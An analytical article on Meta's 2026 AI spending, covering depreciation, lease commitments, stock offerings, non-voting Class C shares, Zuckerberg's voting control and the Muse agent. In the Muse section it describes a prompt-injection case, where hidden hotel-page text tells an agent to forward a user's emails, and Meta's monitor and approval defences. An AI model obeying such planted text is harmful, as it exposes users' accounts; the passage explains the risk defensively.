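In January 2025 Meta lengthened the useful life it assumes for much of its server and network equipment to five and a half years. If Meta bought $30 billion of servers and switched them all on at the start of October 2026, the cost spread evenly over that period would be $5.45 billion of depreciation a year, or $1.36 billion a quarter.

The quarterly charge equals 2.1% of third-quarter revenue, which was $64.6 billion. If the servers had brought in no revenue, the charge would have lowered the reported operating margin from 20% to 18%, or the margin without the legal settlement from 35% to 33%. To keep the margin at 35%, Meta would have needed about $2.1 billion, or 3.3%, more revenue in the quarter. It would have needed still more to cover the servers' electricity and maintenance staff.

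The table shows when the $30 billion would reduce profit. The last column shows the amounts if Meta concludes at the start of 2029 that the servers will be useful only until the end of 2030. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Year | Depreciation over 5.5 years | Depreciation if Meta shortens the life in 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 (one quarter) | 1.36 | 1.36 |
| 2027 | 5.45 | 5.45 |
| 2028 | 5.45 | 5.45 |
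| 2029 | 5.45 | 8.86 |
| 2030 | 5.45 | 8.86 |
| 2031 | 5.45 | 0 |
| 2032 (one quarter) | 1.36 | 0 |

Less than 5% of the servers' cost is charged against 2026 profit, although Meta pays for them that year or soon after. Depreciation starts only when an asset is ready for use, so equipment that can't be used until a building opens affects profit even later.

Meta's accounts show the same delay. In 2025 its capital expenditures rose 84%, but depreciation and amortisation rose only 20%, to $18.6 billion, based on Meta's full-year release. The longer useful life limited the increase. Meta had expected it to reduce 2025 depreciation by about $2.9 billion, and without that reduction the rise would have been about 39%. By the second quarter of 2026, depreciation and amortisation was growing at 46% a year.

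If Meta spends $140 billion in 2026, and assuming 60% goes to equipment that lasts five and a half years and 40% to buildings that last 25, depreciation on those purchases will be roughly $17.5 billion a year once everything is in use. That is nearly as much as the depreciation on all of Meta's assets in 2025. Even if Meta spread the purchases evenly over the year and put each one to use immediately, at most about 6% of the $140 billion would be charged against 2026 profit.

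Meta can afford that charge if its revenue keeps growing. Its guidance implies that 2026 revenue will be about $55 billion higher than in 2025. If revenue grew by the same amount in 2027, $17.5 billion of new depreciation would equal about a third of the increase. But Meta would also have to cover electricity, rented capacity and the first depreciation on whatever it buys in 2027.

### If chips become obsolete sooner

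Shortening the life of the servers in the example leaves their total cost at $30 billion but raises the depreciation charge by $3.4 billion a year in 2029 and 2030. Meta also gets over a year less use from them than it expected. If it stopped using the servers at the start of 2029, it would have to write off the remaining $17.7 billion at once, which is more than its reported operating income for the third quarter of 2026.

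A server can become obsolete while it still works. Once Meta has paid for it, running it makes sense as long as it earns more than its electricity and upkeep cost. But where a site's power supply is fixed, an old server uses electricity that a better one could use. If new chips do three times as much work with the same power, replacing the old ones triples what the site can do, so Meta might retire working equipment early.

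The computing shortage could keep older equipment valuable for longer. If other companies really will pay a significant premium over what Meta paid for its capacity, that capacity has so far held its value well. But Zuckerberg did not say how old that capacity was, and the premium could vanish if supply caught up with demand. Meta can also move older chips to easier work, such as running small models, when new ones take over training. Since Meta's heaviest purchases began only in 2026, it will take several years to find out whether five and a half years was a reasonable assumption.

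### Commitments not yet on the balance sheet

Meta has also committed to pay about $825 billion for things it has not yet received, according to its third-quarter Form 10-Q as reported in 金融界's *Meta未来支出承诺增至约8250亿美元，大部分用于人工智能算力及基础设施* (2026). The table shows how the two main parts of that total have grown, in billions of dollars. The March figures come from Meta's SEC filing, the June figures from Arkolith and the September figures from 金融界.

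| | March 2026 | June 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leases that have not begun | 182.9 | 279.0 | 355.7 |
| Purchases that Meta cannot cancel | 237.7 | 349.3 | 454.5 |
| Total | 420.6 | 628.3 | 810.2 |

The remaining $14.7 billion is the most that Meta may have to pay for certain cloud services over the next five years. It will owe less if the provider sells the capacity to other customers. The terms resemble a deal that the cloud company Nebius announced in March 2026, in which Meta agreed to buy up to $15 billion of whatever capacity Nebius could not sell elsewhere.

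The leases cover data centres and energy facilities and start at various dates up to 2036. Meta records each lease on its balance sheet only when it starts, generally when the building is ready for use. BTW Media warns against treating the total as money Meta has already borrowed, partly because it adds up many years of payments without discounting them. A lease costing $1 billion a year for 30 years adds $30 billion to the total, but at an interest rate of 5% those payments are worth about $15.4 billion today.

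Leases will still reduce profit for a long time. If their average term were 20 years, the $355.7 billion in leases would cost about $18 billion a year once all of them had begun. That is about a fifth of Meta's annualized third-quarter operating income, excluding the settlement. Most of this cost is still to come, and slower revenue growth would not reduce it.

The other contracts cover cloud capacity, electricity, servers and other equipment, and the manufacture of headsets and smart glasses. Their costs reduce profit at different speeds. Of the total, $121.4 billion is due in 2027. If half of that were for cloud capacity used during the year and half for servers, the cloud spending would reduce 2027 profit by the full $60.7 billion. The server spending would reduce it by at most $11 billion, with the rest deducted over later years.

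Nearly all of the increase since July has come from these purchase contracts. The June total for leases that had not yet begun, plus the $68 billion of leases Meta signed in July, comes to $347 billion, about $9 billion less than the September total. Meta may have signed somewhat more than $9 billion of leases since July, because some older leases will have begun and dropped out of the total. Its purchase commitments grew by $105 billion in the third quarter, three times its capital expenditures in the same period.

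### Whether Meta could slow down

In July Li said that Meta wants all the capacity it can get for 2026 and 2027, because it is short now and considers near-term capacity more valuable. To stay flexible for 2028 and beyond, it is securing land and power and building data centres and networks, but will decide later how many chips to buy. By then, Li said, Meta will know much more about demand for its products.

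Building the shell first is a sound plan. Suppose a finished site costs $100, with $35 going to the building and power supply and $65 to the equipment inside. If demand disappoints, the company can still avoid almost two-thirds of the cost by not buying the equipment. If demand is strong, it can quickly fill the building with the newest chips instead of ones it ordered years before. The building will also remain useful through several generations of servers.

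Meta's contracts leave it little of this freedom in 2027. The amount due that year under purchases it cannot cancel rose by almost half in three months, from $81.7 billion to $121.4 billion. Meta's operations generated about $133 billion in cash over the last four quarters. The two figures are not directly comparable, because operating cash flow is measured after cloud and electricity bills are paid. Still, a company with commitments on that scale can't stop spending for a year. This is consistent with what Li said, since Meta never claimed to be keeping its 2027 spending flexible.

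The years after 2027 are a better test of the claim. At the end of June, about $214 billion of Meta's purchase commitments, or 61% of the total, was due in 2028 or later. Much of this may be for cloud capacity and electricity, so Li's statement about chips could still be accurate. But a long cloud contract commits Meta to paying for someone else's chips, which limits its freedom much as buying them would. Meta has not broken down the total by category.

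The data centre leases further limit Meta's ability to adjust its spending. Li argued that the long life of data centres "inherently provides the flexibility" to match investment to the pace of AI adoption. Meta has that flexibility with equipment, which it can postpone buying, but not with rent.

Postponing the chips could also make them harder to get. Li expects computing capacity to remain scarce across the industry for the foreseeable future. When supply is scarce, suppliers tend to favour customers who order early and commit to large volumes, so if Li is right, a company that waits until 2028 may be supplied after its competitors. Meta's own chips would only partly help, because it relies on outside manufacturers to make them.

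Meta could sell or sublet capacity it did not need, and it would make a profit at the prices it described in July. But it would most want to sell if demand for AI fell short of expectations, and other companies would then have spare capacity too, so prices would probably have fallen. The clause that lets a cloud provider resell capacity has the same weakness, and it applies to less than 2% of the $825 billion.

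Slower spending would also improve cash flow much sooner than profit. If Meta stopped ordering servers in 2028, its capital expenditures would fall once it had received and paid for its last orders, but depreciation on the servers it bought in late 2026 would continue into 2032. Zuckerberg argued in October 2025 that Meta could pause and grow into what it had built. That depends on revenue growing fast enough to cover the depreciation during the pause. The advertising business might manage that at its present growth rate, but it would be much harder in a recession, when Meta would have the strongest reason to pause.

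## How Meta plans to pay for the spending

Meta ended September 2026 with $82.4 billion in cash and marketable securities and $83.7 billion of debt, according to *Meta's Unusual Stock Split Comes With a $60 Billion Twist* (Duprey, 2026). Its debt was unchanged from three months earlier, but its cash and securities had fallen from $90.3 billion, so its debt now slightly exceeds them.

Cash fell by $7.9 billion, far more than the quarter's $2.1 billion shortfall in free cash flow, because free cash flow excludes some regular payments. Meta paid $1.36 billion in dividends. If it paid as much tax on employees' shares as in the second quarter, that took another $4.3 billion. Together with the shortfall, these payments would account for nearly all of the fall.

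If operating cash flow stayed at the level of the last four quarters, Meta's existing cash would last nine months at the spending rate it forecasts for the end of the year. Capital expenditures at that rate, $217 billion a year, would exceed operating cash flow by $84 billion. Dividends and taxes on employees' shares would bring the gap to about $106 billion. Operating cash flow will probably grow, so the real gap should be smaller.

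In May, Meta's managers gave the board forecasts that the company would need to raise hundreds of billions of dollars over several years, starting as early as autumn 2026, according to *Meta's forecasts show it must raise hundreds of billions* (Rijo, 2026). A gap of $106 billion a year would total about $320 billion over three years, which is in line with those forecasts.

### Operating cash and the halt to buybacks

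Meta's own business is still its largest source of money. Operations brought in about $97 billion in the first nine months of 2026, more than the $85.8 billion of capital expenditures. Meta pays no interest on this money and doesn't have to persuade lenders or investors to provide it. But it comes almost entirely from advertising, so a recession would reduce it just when other funding became harder to find. Legal costs such as the New Mexico penalty also leave less of it for capital expenditures.

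Meta has also stopped buying back its shares. In a buyback, a company pays cash for its own shares and cancels them, so each remaining share represents a slightly larger part of the company. Meta spent $26.2 billion on buybacks in 2025 but has bought no shares for four quarters in a row, according to *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California* (Gerut, 2026).

Skipping a year of buybacks at the 2025 level saves Meta enough to pay for a little over two months of capital expenditures. But without buybacks, Meta no longer offsets the shares it gives employees, which are worth about $28 billion a year at the 2026 rate. At $625 a share, that is about 45 million shares a year, or 1.8% of shares outstanding, before subtracting the shares Meta withholds for tax.

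Meta can't repeat this saving. If it needs more money in 2027, the dividend is the only regular shareholder payment it could still cut, and a year of dividends would cover about two weeks of capital expenditures.

### Bonds

Meta's debt nearly tripled between September 2025 and June 2026. It then stayed level in the third quarter, so Meta covered that quarter's shortfall with cash it already held.

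Borrowing is cheap for a company as profitable as Meta. At an interest rate of 5%, its debt would cost about $4.2 billion a year, or 3% of its operating cash flow over the last four quarters. Borrowing another $100 billion would add $5 billion a year. Interest reduces taxable profit, so at the federal tax rate of 21%, the effective interest rate would be closer to 4%. Bondholders also don't get votes or a share of future profits.

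Meta must repay its bonds on schedule even if its AI investments earn nothing. Anyone lending to Meta for 30 years also has to consider the roughly $810 billion it has committed to future leases and purchases. Each new lease therefore makes lending to Meta a little riskier, and probably makes further borrowing more expensive.

### Data centres that partners finance

Meta can avoid some borrowing by having an investment company raise most of the money for a data centre and then renting the finished building. It is developing the El Paso site with BlackRock in this way.

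An earlier venture shows how the risk can stay with Meta. In October 2025, funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital took 80% of the Hyperion site in Louisiana, and Meta kept 20%. Meta's leases there initially run for four years, with options to extend, so it can leave early. But it gave the venture a guarantee covering the first 16 years. If Meta leaves during that time and the site has lost too much value, Meta may have to make up some of the loss in cash. That is most likely if demand for AI falls, since few other companies would then want the buildings.

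Partner financing usually costs more than a company's own bonds, because the partner takes some risk and wants a profit. If investors want 6.5% a year on a $10 billion building and Meta could have borrowed at 5.5%, its rent would include an extra $100 million a year. In return, Meta puts up less of its own money and can issue more bonds for other purposes. The terms differ between ventures. For El Paso, the cost and risk to Meta depend on how long it must pay rent and who bears the loss if it leaves.

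### The October share sales

On 26 October, five days after its results, Meta offered $22.5 billion of Class A stock, its ordinary shares with one vote each, and $12.5 billion of preferred stock that will later convert into ordinary shares. It priced both offerings the same day and increased the Class A sale to $25 billion, according to dpa-AFX's *Meta Upsizes Class A Stock Offering To $25 Bln* (2026).

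According to EconoTimes' *Meta Prices $25 Billion Class A Offering at $625 Per Share* (2026), Meta is raising the $25 billion through forward sale agreements, which set a price now for shares that it will issue later. Units of Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs agreed to supply 40 million shares for the public sale at $625 each, and they can borrow existing shares to do so. Meta expects to receive about $24.9 billion, but only when the agreements settle, by 19 November 2027 at the latest. It would normally issue new shares then, which the banks could use to return the ones they borrowed.

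The arrangement suits a company that doesn't need money yet but expects to in 2027. Meta has fixed the price, and existing shareholders' stakes don't shrink until it issues the shares. Meta will have sold too cheaply if the share price rises before then, and will have gained at the expense of the investors who paid $625 if it falls.

The preferred stock brings in cash sooner. Mandatory convertible preferred stock usually pays a fixed dividend for a few years and then turns into ordinary shares. Holders get more shares if the price has fallen and fewer if it has risen, within set limits. For Meta, it resembles a loan repaid in shares, so the company does not have to repay $12.5 billion in cash on a fixed date. Meta also planned to give the underwriters an option to buy 15% more, which would add about $1.9 billion.

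Meta also plans to sell up to $60 billion of new shares through an at-the-market programme, gradually and at the current market price, according to Dow Jones' *Meta Plans $35 Billion Stock Offering to Power AI Buildout* (2026). In October, it had not agreed terms for the programme and did not expect to start before the first quarter of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Launches $35 Billion Stock Offerings, Outlines Up to $60 Billion More* (2026). With the larger Class A sale, the whole plan comes to $97.5 billion, or about eight months of capital expenditures at the 2026 rate.

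Issuing shares has a cost even though Meta pays no interest on them. If Meta kept earning $7.40 a share each quarter, as it did in the third quarter excluding the settlement, each new share would have a claim on about $30 of annual profit. That is 4.7% of the $625 share price, somewhat more than a 5% bond costs after tax, and the claim would grow with Meta's profit. Raising the full $97.5 billion at that price would increase the number of shares by about 6%. As Duprey points out, total profit must then grow by the same percentage for existing shareholders to break even. Shares have the advantage over bonds that Meta never has to repay the money if its AI investments fail.

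### How Class C stock works

Under the $60 billion programme, Meta would sell Class C shares, which do not exist yet. Meta's *Schedule 14C* (2026), an information statement for shareholders filed on 21 October, describes the new shares as having no votes. When the change takes effect on 19 January 2027, shareholders will become entitled to one Class C share for each share they hold. Class A shares will keep their one vote each. Zuckerberg holds mostly Class B shares, which have ten votes each.

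Giving out these shares raises no cash. An investor with 100 Class A shares at $625 each, worth $62,500 in total, will receive 100 Class C shares. Because the company is worth the same but has twice as many shares, each should then trade at about $312.50. Her stock will still be worth $62,500, and her share of the company and of the votes will not change.

Meta receives money only when it later issues and sells more Class C shares. Raising $60 billion at $312.50 a share would require selling 192 million shares, almost 4% of the roughly 5.1 billion shares of all classes that would exist by then. Those sales would reduce each existing shareholder's stake in the company without changing anyone's share of the votes. Meta also plans to use Class C stock to pay employees and buy other companies.

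Distributing more than 2.5 billion non-voting shares before selling any should help Meta get a good price. If it started by selling a small number of them, they would be harder to trade, and buyers would probably want a discount. Each percentage point of discount would cost Meta about $600 million on a $60 billion sale.

### How close Zuckerberg is to losing his majority

Zuckerberg controls 60.6% of Meta's votes but owns 13.4% of the company. If his own votes stayed the same, Meta would have to increase the total number of votes by about 21% for his share to fall to 50%.

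According to the information statement, Zuckerberg's holding companies own 315.8 million Class B shares, which carry 3.16 billion votes, or 56.1% of the total. All of Meta's shares therefore carry about 5.63 billion votes, and 21.2% of that is 1.19 billion. Class A shares carry one vote each, so Meta could issue 1.19 billion new ones, almost half as many shares as it has now, before Zuckerberg lost his majority.

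According to Gerut, the filing said Meta could have raised roughly $700 billion of equity before Zuckerberg lost majority control. The value of 1.19 billion shares matches that figure. They are worth about $693 billion at $580.60 a share, the starting price for targets in Zuckerberg's agreement with Meta, and about $746 billion at the October offering price.

The table compares several separate cases, all at $625 a share before the Class C dividend.

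| Case | Zuckerberg's votes | Zuckerberg's stake |
|---|---|---|
| Before the October sales | 60.6% | 13.4% |
| Meta issues $25 billion of Class A stock | 60.2% | 13.2% |
| Meta issues $97.5 billion of Class A stock | 59.0% | 12.6% |
| Meta issues $746 billion of Class A stock | 50.0% | 9.1% |
| Zuckerberg sells $25 billion of Class B stock | 57.1% | 11.8% |
| Zuckerberg sells all his Class C stock | 60.6% | 6.7% |

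Meta's current fundraising plan hardly threatens his control. Even if all $97.5 billion came from voting shares, he would keep 59% of the votes.

Zuckerberg's voting power would fall much more if he sold his own stock, because a Class B share becomes a Class A share when he sells it. He loses ten votes and the buyer gains one. Selling $25 billion of his stock would reduce his voting power by about 3.5 percentage points, roughly eight times as much as if Meta issued the same amount. He would lose his majority after selling about $68 billion, or a third of his holding. Class C stock therefore helps Zuckerberg raise money for himself more than it helps Meta raise the sums it has announced so far.

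Buybacks had been strengthening Zuckerberg's control by cancelling other shareholders' voting shares. Gerut reports that they helped raise his share of the votes from 53.7% in 2013 to 60.6%. Without buybacks, new employee shares would reduce his voting power by at most about half a percentage point a year at the current rate. Paying employees in Class C stock would prevent that reduction.

### How the board negotiated the plan

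A special committee of three directors, Robert Kimmitt, Charlie Songhurst and Tony Xu, met 33 times over eight months. Management forecast that Meta would need to raise a great deal of money, but Zuckerberg told the committee he would not support a large equity sale that reduced his voting power, Rijo reported.

A proposed California tax on billionaires added to the pressure. *Zuckerberg would be 'paying to serve' under wealth tax, Meta says* (Dina, 2026) reports that on 8 July Zuckerberg told Kimmitt that the tax could force him to sell shares and that he had taken a salary of $1 a year since 2013. On 3 August his lawyers asked for a pay package like those other founders had recently received.

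That month Zuckerberg also asked for 20 Class C shares for every existing share, according to *Meta shareholders sue Zuckerberg to block his non-voting share plan* (Dina, 2026). The ratio determines how much of his stake he could sell without losing votes. At one for one, half of his stake would be in non-voting shares. At 20 for one, the non-voting portion would rise to 20/21, or about 95%. He could then have sold all his non-voting shares and kept 60.6% of the votes while owning only 0.6% of the company.

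The committee called the request "excessive". It offered a dividend of new shares that Meta would pay only if the tax passed, and only in the amount needed to cover it. The talks became so tense that its members discussed resigning. At a board dinner on 9 September, Zuckerberg said he would put his Palo Alto home up for sale on 13 September. The two sides agreed terms on 14 September.

The final agreement gives one Class C share for each existing share, whether or not the tax passed. Zuckerberg can sell 20% of his Class C shares immediately, which is 10% of his total stake. Shareholders who are suing him value that at $23.8 billion, though at the October offering price it would be about $21 billion. The other 80% is released at 2.5% a quarter while he leads the company, so the full release takes eight years. Gerut describes these shares as "stapled" to his voting shares. He can sell one only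 if he also sells or converts a voting share, a restriction that presumably ends on the Class C share's release date.

In return, Zuckerberg agreed to live in California, or wherever Meta has its headquarters, for eight years while he leads the company. The only exception is for "material unforeseen circumstances".

The agreement also allows further Class C dividends. Shareholders receive one each time the share price doubles from $580.60, if returns have averaged at least 10% a year. That is close to the long-run average return on US shares, and a share price that grows by 10% a year doubles in a little over seven years, though Meta calls its price targets "extraordinary". Each further dividend would put more of Zuckerberg's stake into shares without votes, so he could eventually sell more than half of his stake and keep his majority of the votes.

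Zuckerberg's holding companies approved the plan in writing on 20 October, one day before Meta published it. Under Delaware law this was the only shareholder approval the plan needed, so Meta did not ask anyone else to vote.

### Raising money before competitors do

The committee wanted the new shares ready soon because "timing is important to secure capital before competitors saturate various funding options", it wrote in a passage quoted by Rijo. It named Alphabet, SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI as competitors. It said that Meta had enough money for its current needs, and that management hoped to have Class C stock available by the end of 2026.

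The concern is reasonable. Investment funds usually limit how much they put into one industry, so a fund that has just bought a lot of OpenAI stock may be able to invest less in Meta. Several large sales close together could also push prices down.

But this reason for raising money early doesn't explain why Meta would sell shares without votes. Meta sold $25 billion of voting shares in October, almost three months before Class C stock was due to exist. It needed non-voting shares because Zuckerberg refused to accept much dilution of his votes.

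### The wealth tax and the November vote

California's Proposition 40 would have charged billionaires a one-time 5% tax on most of their wealth, including their stakes in companies (Kaplow, 2026, *California voters defeat billionaire tax proposal that divided Democrats*). Zuckerberg's Meta shares were worth about $213 billion at the October offering price, and 5% of that value is about $10.7 billion.

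Meta argued that Zuckerberg "would effectively be paying to serve" as chief executive if the tax passed. But the tax applied to people who lived in California on 1 January 2026, so he would have owed it even if he had resigned or moved away later that year.

The filing's stronger point is that the tax could weaken Zuckerberg's control. Meta estimated that selling enough shares to pay it could reduce his votes to about 53%. That would require selling about 82 million Class B shares, worth around $51 billion, which is far more than he would need to pay a $10.7 billion bill. Income tax on the sale would explain part of the difference. Meta may also have assumed that the measure could value a founder's stake by its share of the votes, as some critics thought. A 5% tax on 60.6% of Meta would come to about $48 billion.

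If Zuckerberg's share of the votes had fallen to 53%, Meta could have issued only about $184 billion of new voting shares before he lost his majority, rather than $746 billion. The forecasts of hundreds of billions could have exceeded $184 billion. If the 53% estimate was realistic, the committee had some reason to treat the tax and Meta's funding as one problem.

California voters rejected Prop 40, a tax on billionaires, on 3 November. Its opponents outspent its supporters by more than ten to one, and the union SEIU-UHW plans to try again in 2028, according to CalMatters' *California voters reject Prop 40 billionaire tax* (2026).

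The result removed Zuckerberg's most urgent reason to sell shares but did not cancel the plan, because the Class C dividend depends on Meta's new charter taking effect, not on the tax. Under the committee's August offer, shareholders would now receive no Class C dividend. Instead, Zuckerberg will be free in January to sell stock worth at least $20 billion at the October price without losing any voting power. He may still want to sell, since he has promised Meta shares to the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropic organisation he founded with his wife, Priscilla Chan.

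### What other shareholders gain and lose

The best argument for the plan is that Zuckerberg could have blocked a large sale of voting shares, because he can elect every director. Without Class C stock, Meta might have relied more on bonds and leases, which it must pay even if demand for AI is weaker than expected. The committee also avoided giving him a pay package, which would have cost other shareholders money.

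Other shareholders give up little voting power in practice, because they hold 39.4% of the votes and already can't outvote Zuckerberg. Meta would have to issue about $746 billion of voting shares at the October price before they could, unless he also sold many of his own.

Selling his Class C stock would make Zuckerberg's interests match other shareholders' less closely. He decides how Meta spends $140 billion a year, and he currently bears about 13 cents of every dollar that shareholders lose on a bad investment. If he sold all his Class C stock, he would bear less than 7 cents and keep the same power. His remaining stake would still be worth more than $100 billion at the October price, so losses would still matter to him. But investors who put new money into Class C stock would have no vote on how he used it.

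Existing shareholders could also face much more dilution than the current plan implies. If Meta raised $300 billion by selling 960 million Class C shares at $312.50 each, existing holders would be left with 84% of the company. They would gain only if the data centres and chips bought with the money increased Meta's total profit by more than 19%.

### The shareholders' lawsuit

On 27 October, two funds of the Steamfitters Local 449 union and two individual investors sued Zuckerberg and Meta's other directors in the Delaware Court of Chancery. They want the court to block the plan before 19 January. Dina reports that they accuse Zuckerberg of having "bullied" the committee by threatening to oppose new voting shares and to leave California. They say the threat to leave was empty because moving would not have spared him the tax.

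Their case also depends on whether the committee was independent. Since a 2025 change to Delaware law, approval by an independent committee can protect many deals with a controlling shareholder from such lawsuits. Xu told the other directors that he was a friend of Zuckerberg but said this would not affect his judgement. According to the plaintiffs, he also gave at least $2 million to a political committee that opposed the tax. Meta describes all three members as independent and disinterested, and their recommendation was unanimous.

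The record of the talks partly supports both sides. The committee did not simply approve whatever Zuckerberg wanted, since it rejected the 20-for-one request, limited how quickly he can sell and considered resigning. But it also dropped its condition that he would get new shares only if the tax passed, and it reached agreement one day after the date he had set for listing his home.

Shareholders have stopped a similar plan before. In 2016 Meta, then called Facebook, proposed giving two non-voting shares for each existing share so that Zuckerberg could fund his philanthropy and keep control. Investors sued, and the company dropped the plan in September 2017, shortly before the trial.

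If the court blocks Class C stock this time, Meta could still try to raise the planned $60 billion by selling Class A shares. At the October price, that would reduce Zuckerberg's share of the votes by about one percentage point, so the main obstacle would be getting his agreement.

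## Judging Muse and Muse Wonder as milestones

Meta must eventually earn a return from AI products on the money it is raising. In its October release, Meta presents Muse and Muse Wonder as milestones "this quarter" on the way to "personal superintelligence for everyone".

Muse launched on 8 September, about three weeks before the quarter ended, though Veiga dates the launch to August. Muse Wonder followed on 12 October, twelve days after the quarter ended.

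### What "personal superintelligence" means

Zuckerberg uses "personal superintelligence" to mean a capable agent for every person that understands what they want and helps them get it. His examples on the October call included keeping up relationships, saving time and money, running a business and creative work, according to 东方财富网. Superintelligence usually means AI far beyond human abilities, but his definition is about who has the AI and what it does for them. It sets no minimum level of ability, so an agent could meet it while being worse at most tasks than a good human assistant.

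Meta doesn't claim that Muse has reached the goal. Meta's launch announcement, *Introducing Muse* (2026), calls the agent "a first step". In *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (2026), Sheasha, an engineer and vice president at Meta, writes that staff who tried it saw "glimmers" of personal superintelligence because it knew its user, worked in the background and built its own tools.

Zuckerberg also uses "superintelligence" in its usual sense. He told analysts in October that he believed Meta could reach it by continuing to build larger models. Progress towards one goal is not necessarily progress towards the other. If millions of people let an agent do their shopping, Meta would have a popular product but little evidence that it was closer to AI that outperforms the best scientists.

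He also gave a political reason for the personal version, arguing that prosperity comes from empowering individuals and that safety depends on a balance of power. Muse only partly fits this argument. Each person directs their own agent, but Meta runs all the agents on its servers and can change or withdraw them.

### What Muse does and how it reaches a user's accounts

People message Muse in its own app or in WhatsApp. It can open a browser, fill in forms, send email, book travel and negotiate a lower bill. It keeps working after users close the app, and contacts them when something changes or it needs approval.

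Each user's agent runs on its own virtual machine, a walled-off computer in Meta's cloud with a browser and storage. Users can link it to other services, such as an email account, a calendar, a car or Instagram, through connectors. They choose how much each connector allows, so Muse might be able to read someone's mail but not send any. Muse can also write new connectors for services that let software connect to them.

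Muse can pay for things with Link, a digital wallet from the payments company Stripe. Link creates a card number that works only once, so the shop never sees the user's real card number.

An agent with this much access is an attractive target for an attack that security researchers call prompt injection. Suppose a user asks Muse to find a cheap hotel, and one hotel's web page contains hidden text instructing any AI that reads it to forward the user's latest emails to a stranger. The agent may follow that instruction because language models receive instructions and ordinary text in the same form.

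Sheasha writes that Meta designed the system on the assumption that the agent may be under attack. Muse works in a sealed part of the virtual machine, with the user's passwords stored outside it, and can log in with a password without reading it. A separate program called the Sentinel checks everything Muse tries to send to the internet and asks the user for permission when needed. In the hotel example, the Sentinel would have to detect that forwarding emails is unrelated to booking a room.

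Hiding the passwords stops an attacker from stealing them, but not from misusing the accounts, because an agent with permission to send email can do damage without knowing the password. If Muse often asks users for approval, they may start to approve requests without reading them, and if it asks rarely, more depends on the Sentinel's judgement.

Even very good protections would let some attacks through at Meta's scale. If 1% of the roughly 2.5 million agents in use on a given day met an attack and the protections stopped 99.99% of attacks, two or three would still succeed. Meta accepts that Muse "can and will still make mistakes". The company pays outside researchers up to $300,000 for finding flaws, including up to $130,000 for a prompt injection that affects a single user.

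Meta promises not to share Muse conversations, or the data on a user's virtual machine, with its advertising systems. The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* contrasted that promise with Meta's history of building the world's largest behavioural advertising business. On the October call, Zuckerberg said users could also connect Muse to Meta's other services to better personalise their content and ads. Both statements can be true if the connection is optional, but then the promise protects only people who decline to connect Muse. Meta may also train its models on what people do with Muse unless they opt out.

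Meta has promised a stronger version for later in 2026, in which only the user holds the key that unlocks the virtual machine's data. Until then, users have to trust Meta not to look at that data.

### What the early usage figures show

More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up Muse in its first month and a half, according to Global News' *Meta's AI strategy focused on Muse growth as legal challenges dent earnings* (2026). That is between 2% and 3% of the two countries' population. The count runs to 21 October, so it includes three weeks after the quarter ended.

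The number of people who have set up Muse doesn't show how many still use it. Zuckerberg said about 25% of them used it on any given day. That could mean that 2.5 million people use it every day and the other 7.5 million have stopped, or that all 10 million use it about twice a week. Meta could settle this by publishing how many people use Muse at least once a month.

New users can also inflate the daily figure. Suppose 35% of people use Muse on a given day in their first three weeks, and 15% do after that. If people had signed up at a steady rate for six weeks, half of the accounts would be less than three weeks old and the average would be 25%. The average would then fall towards 15% as the accounts aged.

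Zuckerberg offered some evidence against such a decline. He said that retention improved the longer early users had been using Muse. That would be encouraging if it held for everyone who signed up in the first week, but retention also appears to improve when less keen users leave and are no longer counted. He also said retention was more than twice as high as for Threads just after its launch, and higher than other AI apps had at the start. The Threads figure is easy to beat, because daily use of the app fell sharply in the weeks after it opened in 2023. Threads later recovered, and Zuckerberg says it now has more monthly users than X, so early retention is a poor guide to how a Meta product does in the long run.

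Shopping is the most common use. More than a quarter of users do something related to shopping, and the average order, including travel, is above $200. A few expensive bookings could account for much of that average. For example, nine $50 orders and one $1,600 flight average $205. Meta did not say how many orders were completed, so the total value of purchases through Muse is unknown.

Meta's partners also noticed the demand. Plaid, which links apps to people's bank accounts, told Meta that no other service had sent it so much traffic through a connector. *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Meta had to ask Stripe to raise its credit limits in the first week. People are therefore buying things through Muse, not just trying it out, and are spending more than the companies had planned for, though judging how much would require knowing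 the original limits.

### Why computing costs hold back a global launch

An agent needs far more computing than a chatbot. A chatbot can often answer a question by running its model once, but an agent that books a flight may run its model dozens of times because it has to read each page, decide what to click and go back over what it has already seen. Muse also needs a virtual machine for every user, and the Sentinel and other safety models need computing of their own.

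Meta has not published what a task costs, but its prices for outside customers allow a rough estimate. Muse launched on Muse Spark, an earlier and cheaper model than Muse Wonder. ModelIndex.ai's *Muse Wonder API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists Muse Spark 1.3 at $1.25 per million tokens read and $4.25 per million written. If a shopping task involved reading 2 million tokens and writing 50,000, it would cost $2.71. A person who gave Muse one such task a day would use about $990 of computing a year.

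That is too much for a free product. At the third-quarter rate, Meta earns about $69 a year in advertising per daily user worldwide, though Zuckerberg put the figure for American users in the hundreds of dollars. An agent costs about the same to run wherever its user lives, but revenue per user varies greatly, so a launch in poorer countries would add costs much faster than income.

Meta's real costs are probably well below its list prices, which include a profit margin. It can also save money by reusing work on repeated text. Muse Wonder's list price is $4 per million tokens of new text but $0.20 for text the model has recently processed and can reuse. If 90% of what an agent read were repeated text, this discount would cut the cost of reading by about 86%. Meta presumably reuses work this way already, so it can't count the whole saving towards future gains.

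Zuckerberg said Meta would make cheaper models by distilling its best ones, which means training a small model to imitate a large one. He also said a lighter model with the intelligence of Muse Wonder would arrive soon.

The tenfold gain in efficiency that Zuckerberg is aiming for would bring the $990 in the example down to $99. Meta could afford that for an American user who brings in several hundred dollars, but it is still more than the $69 Meta earns from the average user worldwide. A global launch would also need more capacity. One billion users would be 100 times the current number, so if each used Muse as much as people do today, they would need ten times the computing Muse uses now, even after the tenfold gain. Zuckerberg said Meta was building enough capacity over the next few years to serve more than 1 billion people.

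### What Muse could earn

Meta has not reported any revenue from Muse. Zuckerberg said it could come from fees that businesses pay on sales Muse helps complete, and from subscriptions for people who want the best models or heavy use and for companies that use Muse for work. TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop* lists the two paid plans at $20 and $100 a month and reports that Meta expects most people to stay on the free one.

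Meta's accounts suggest that any income so far is small. The apps' non-advertising revenue, which includes subscriptions, rose by only about $90 million from the second quarter to the third. Most or all of that increase probably came from WhatsApp messaging and older subscriptions.

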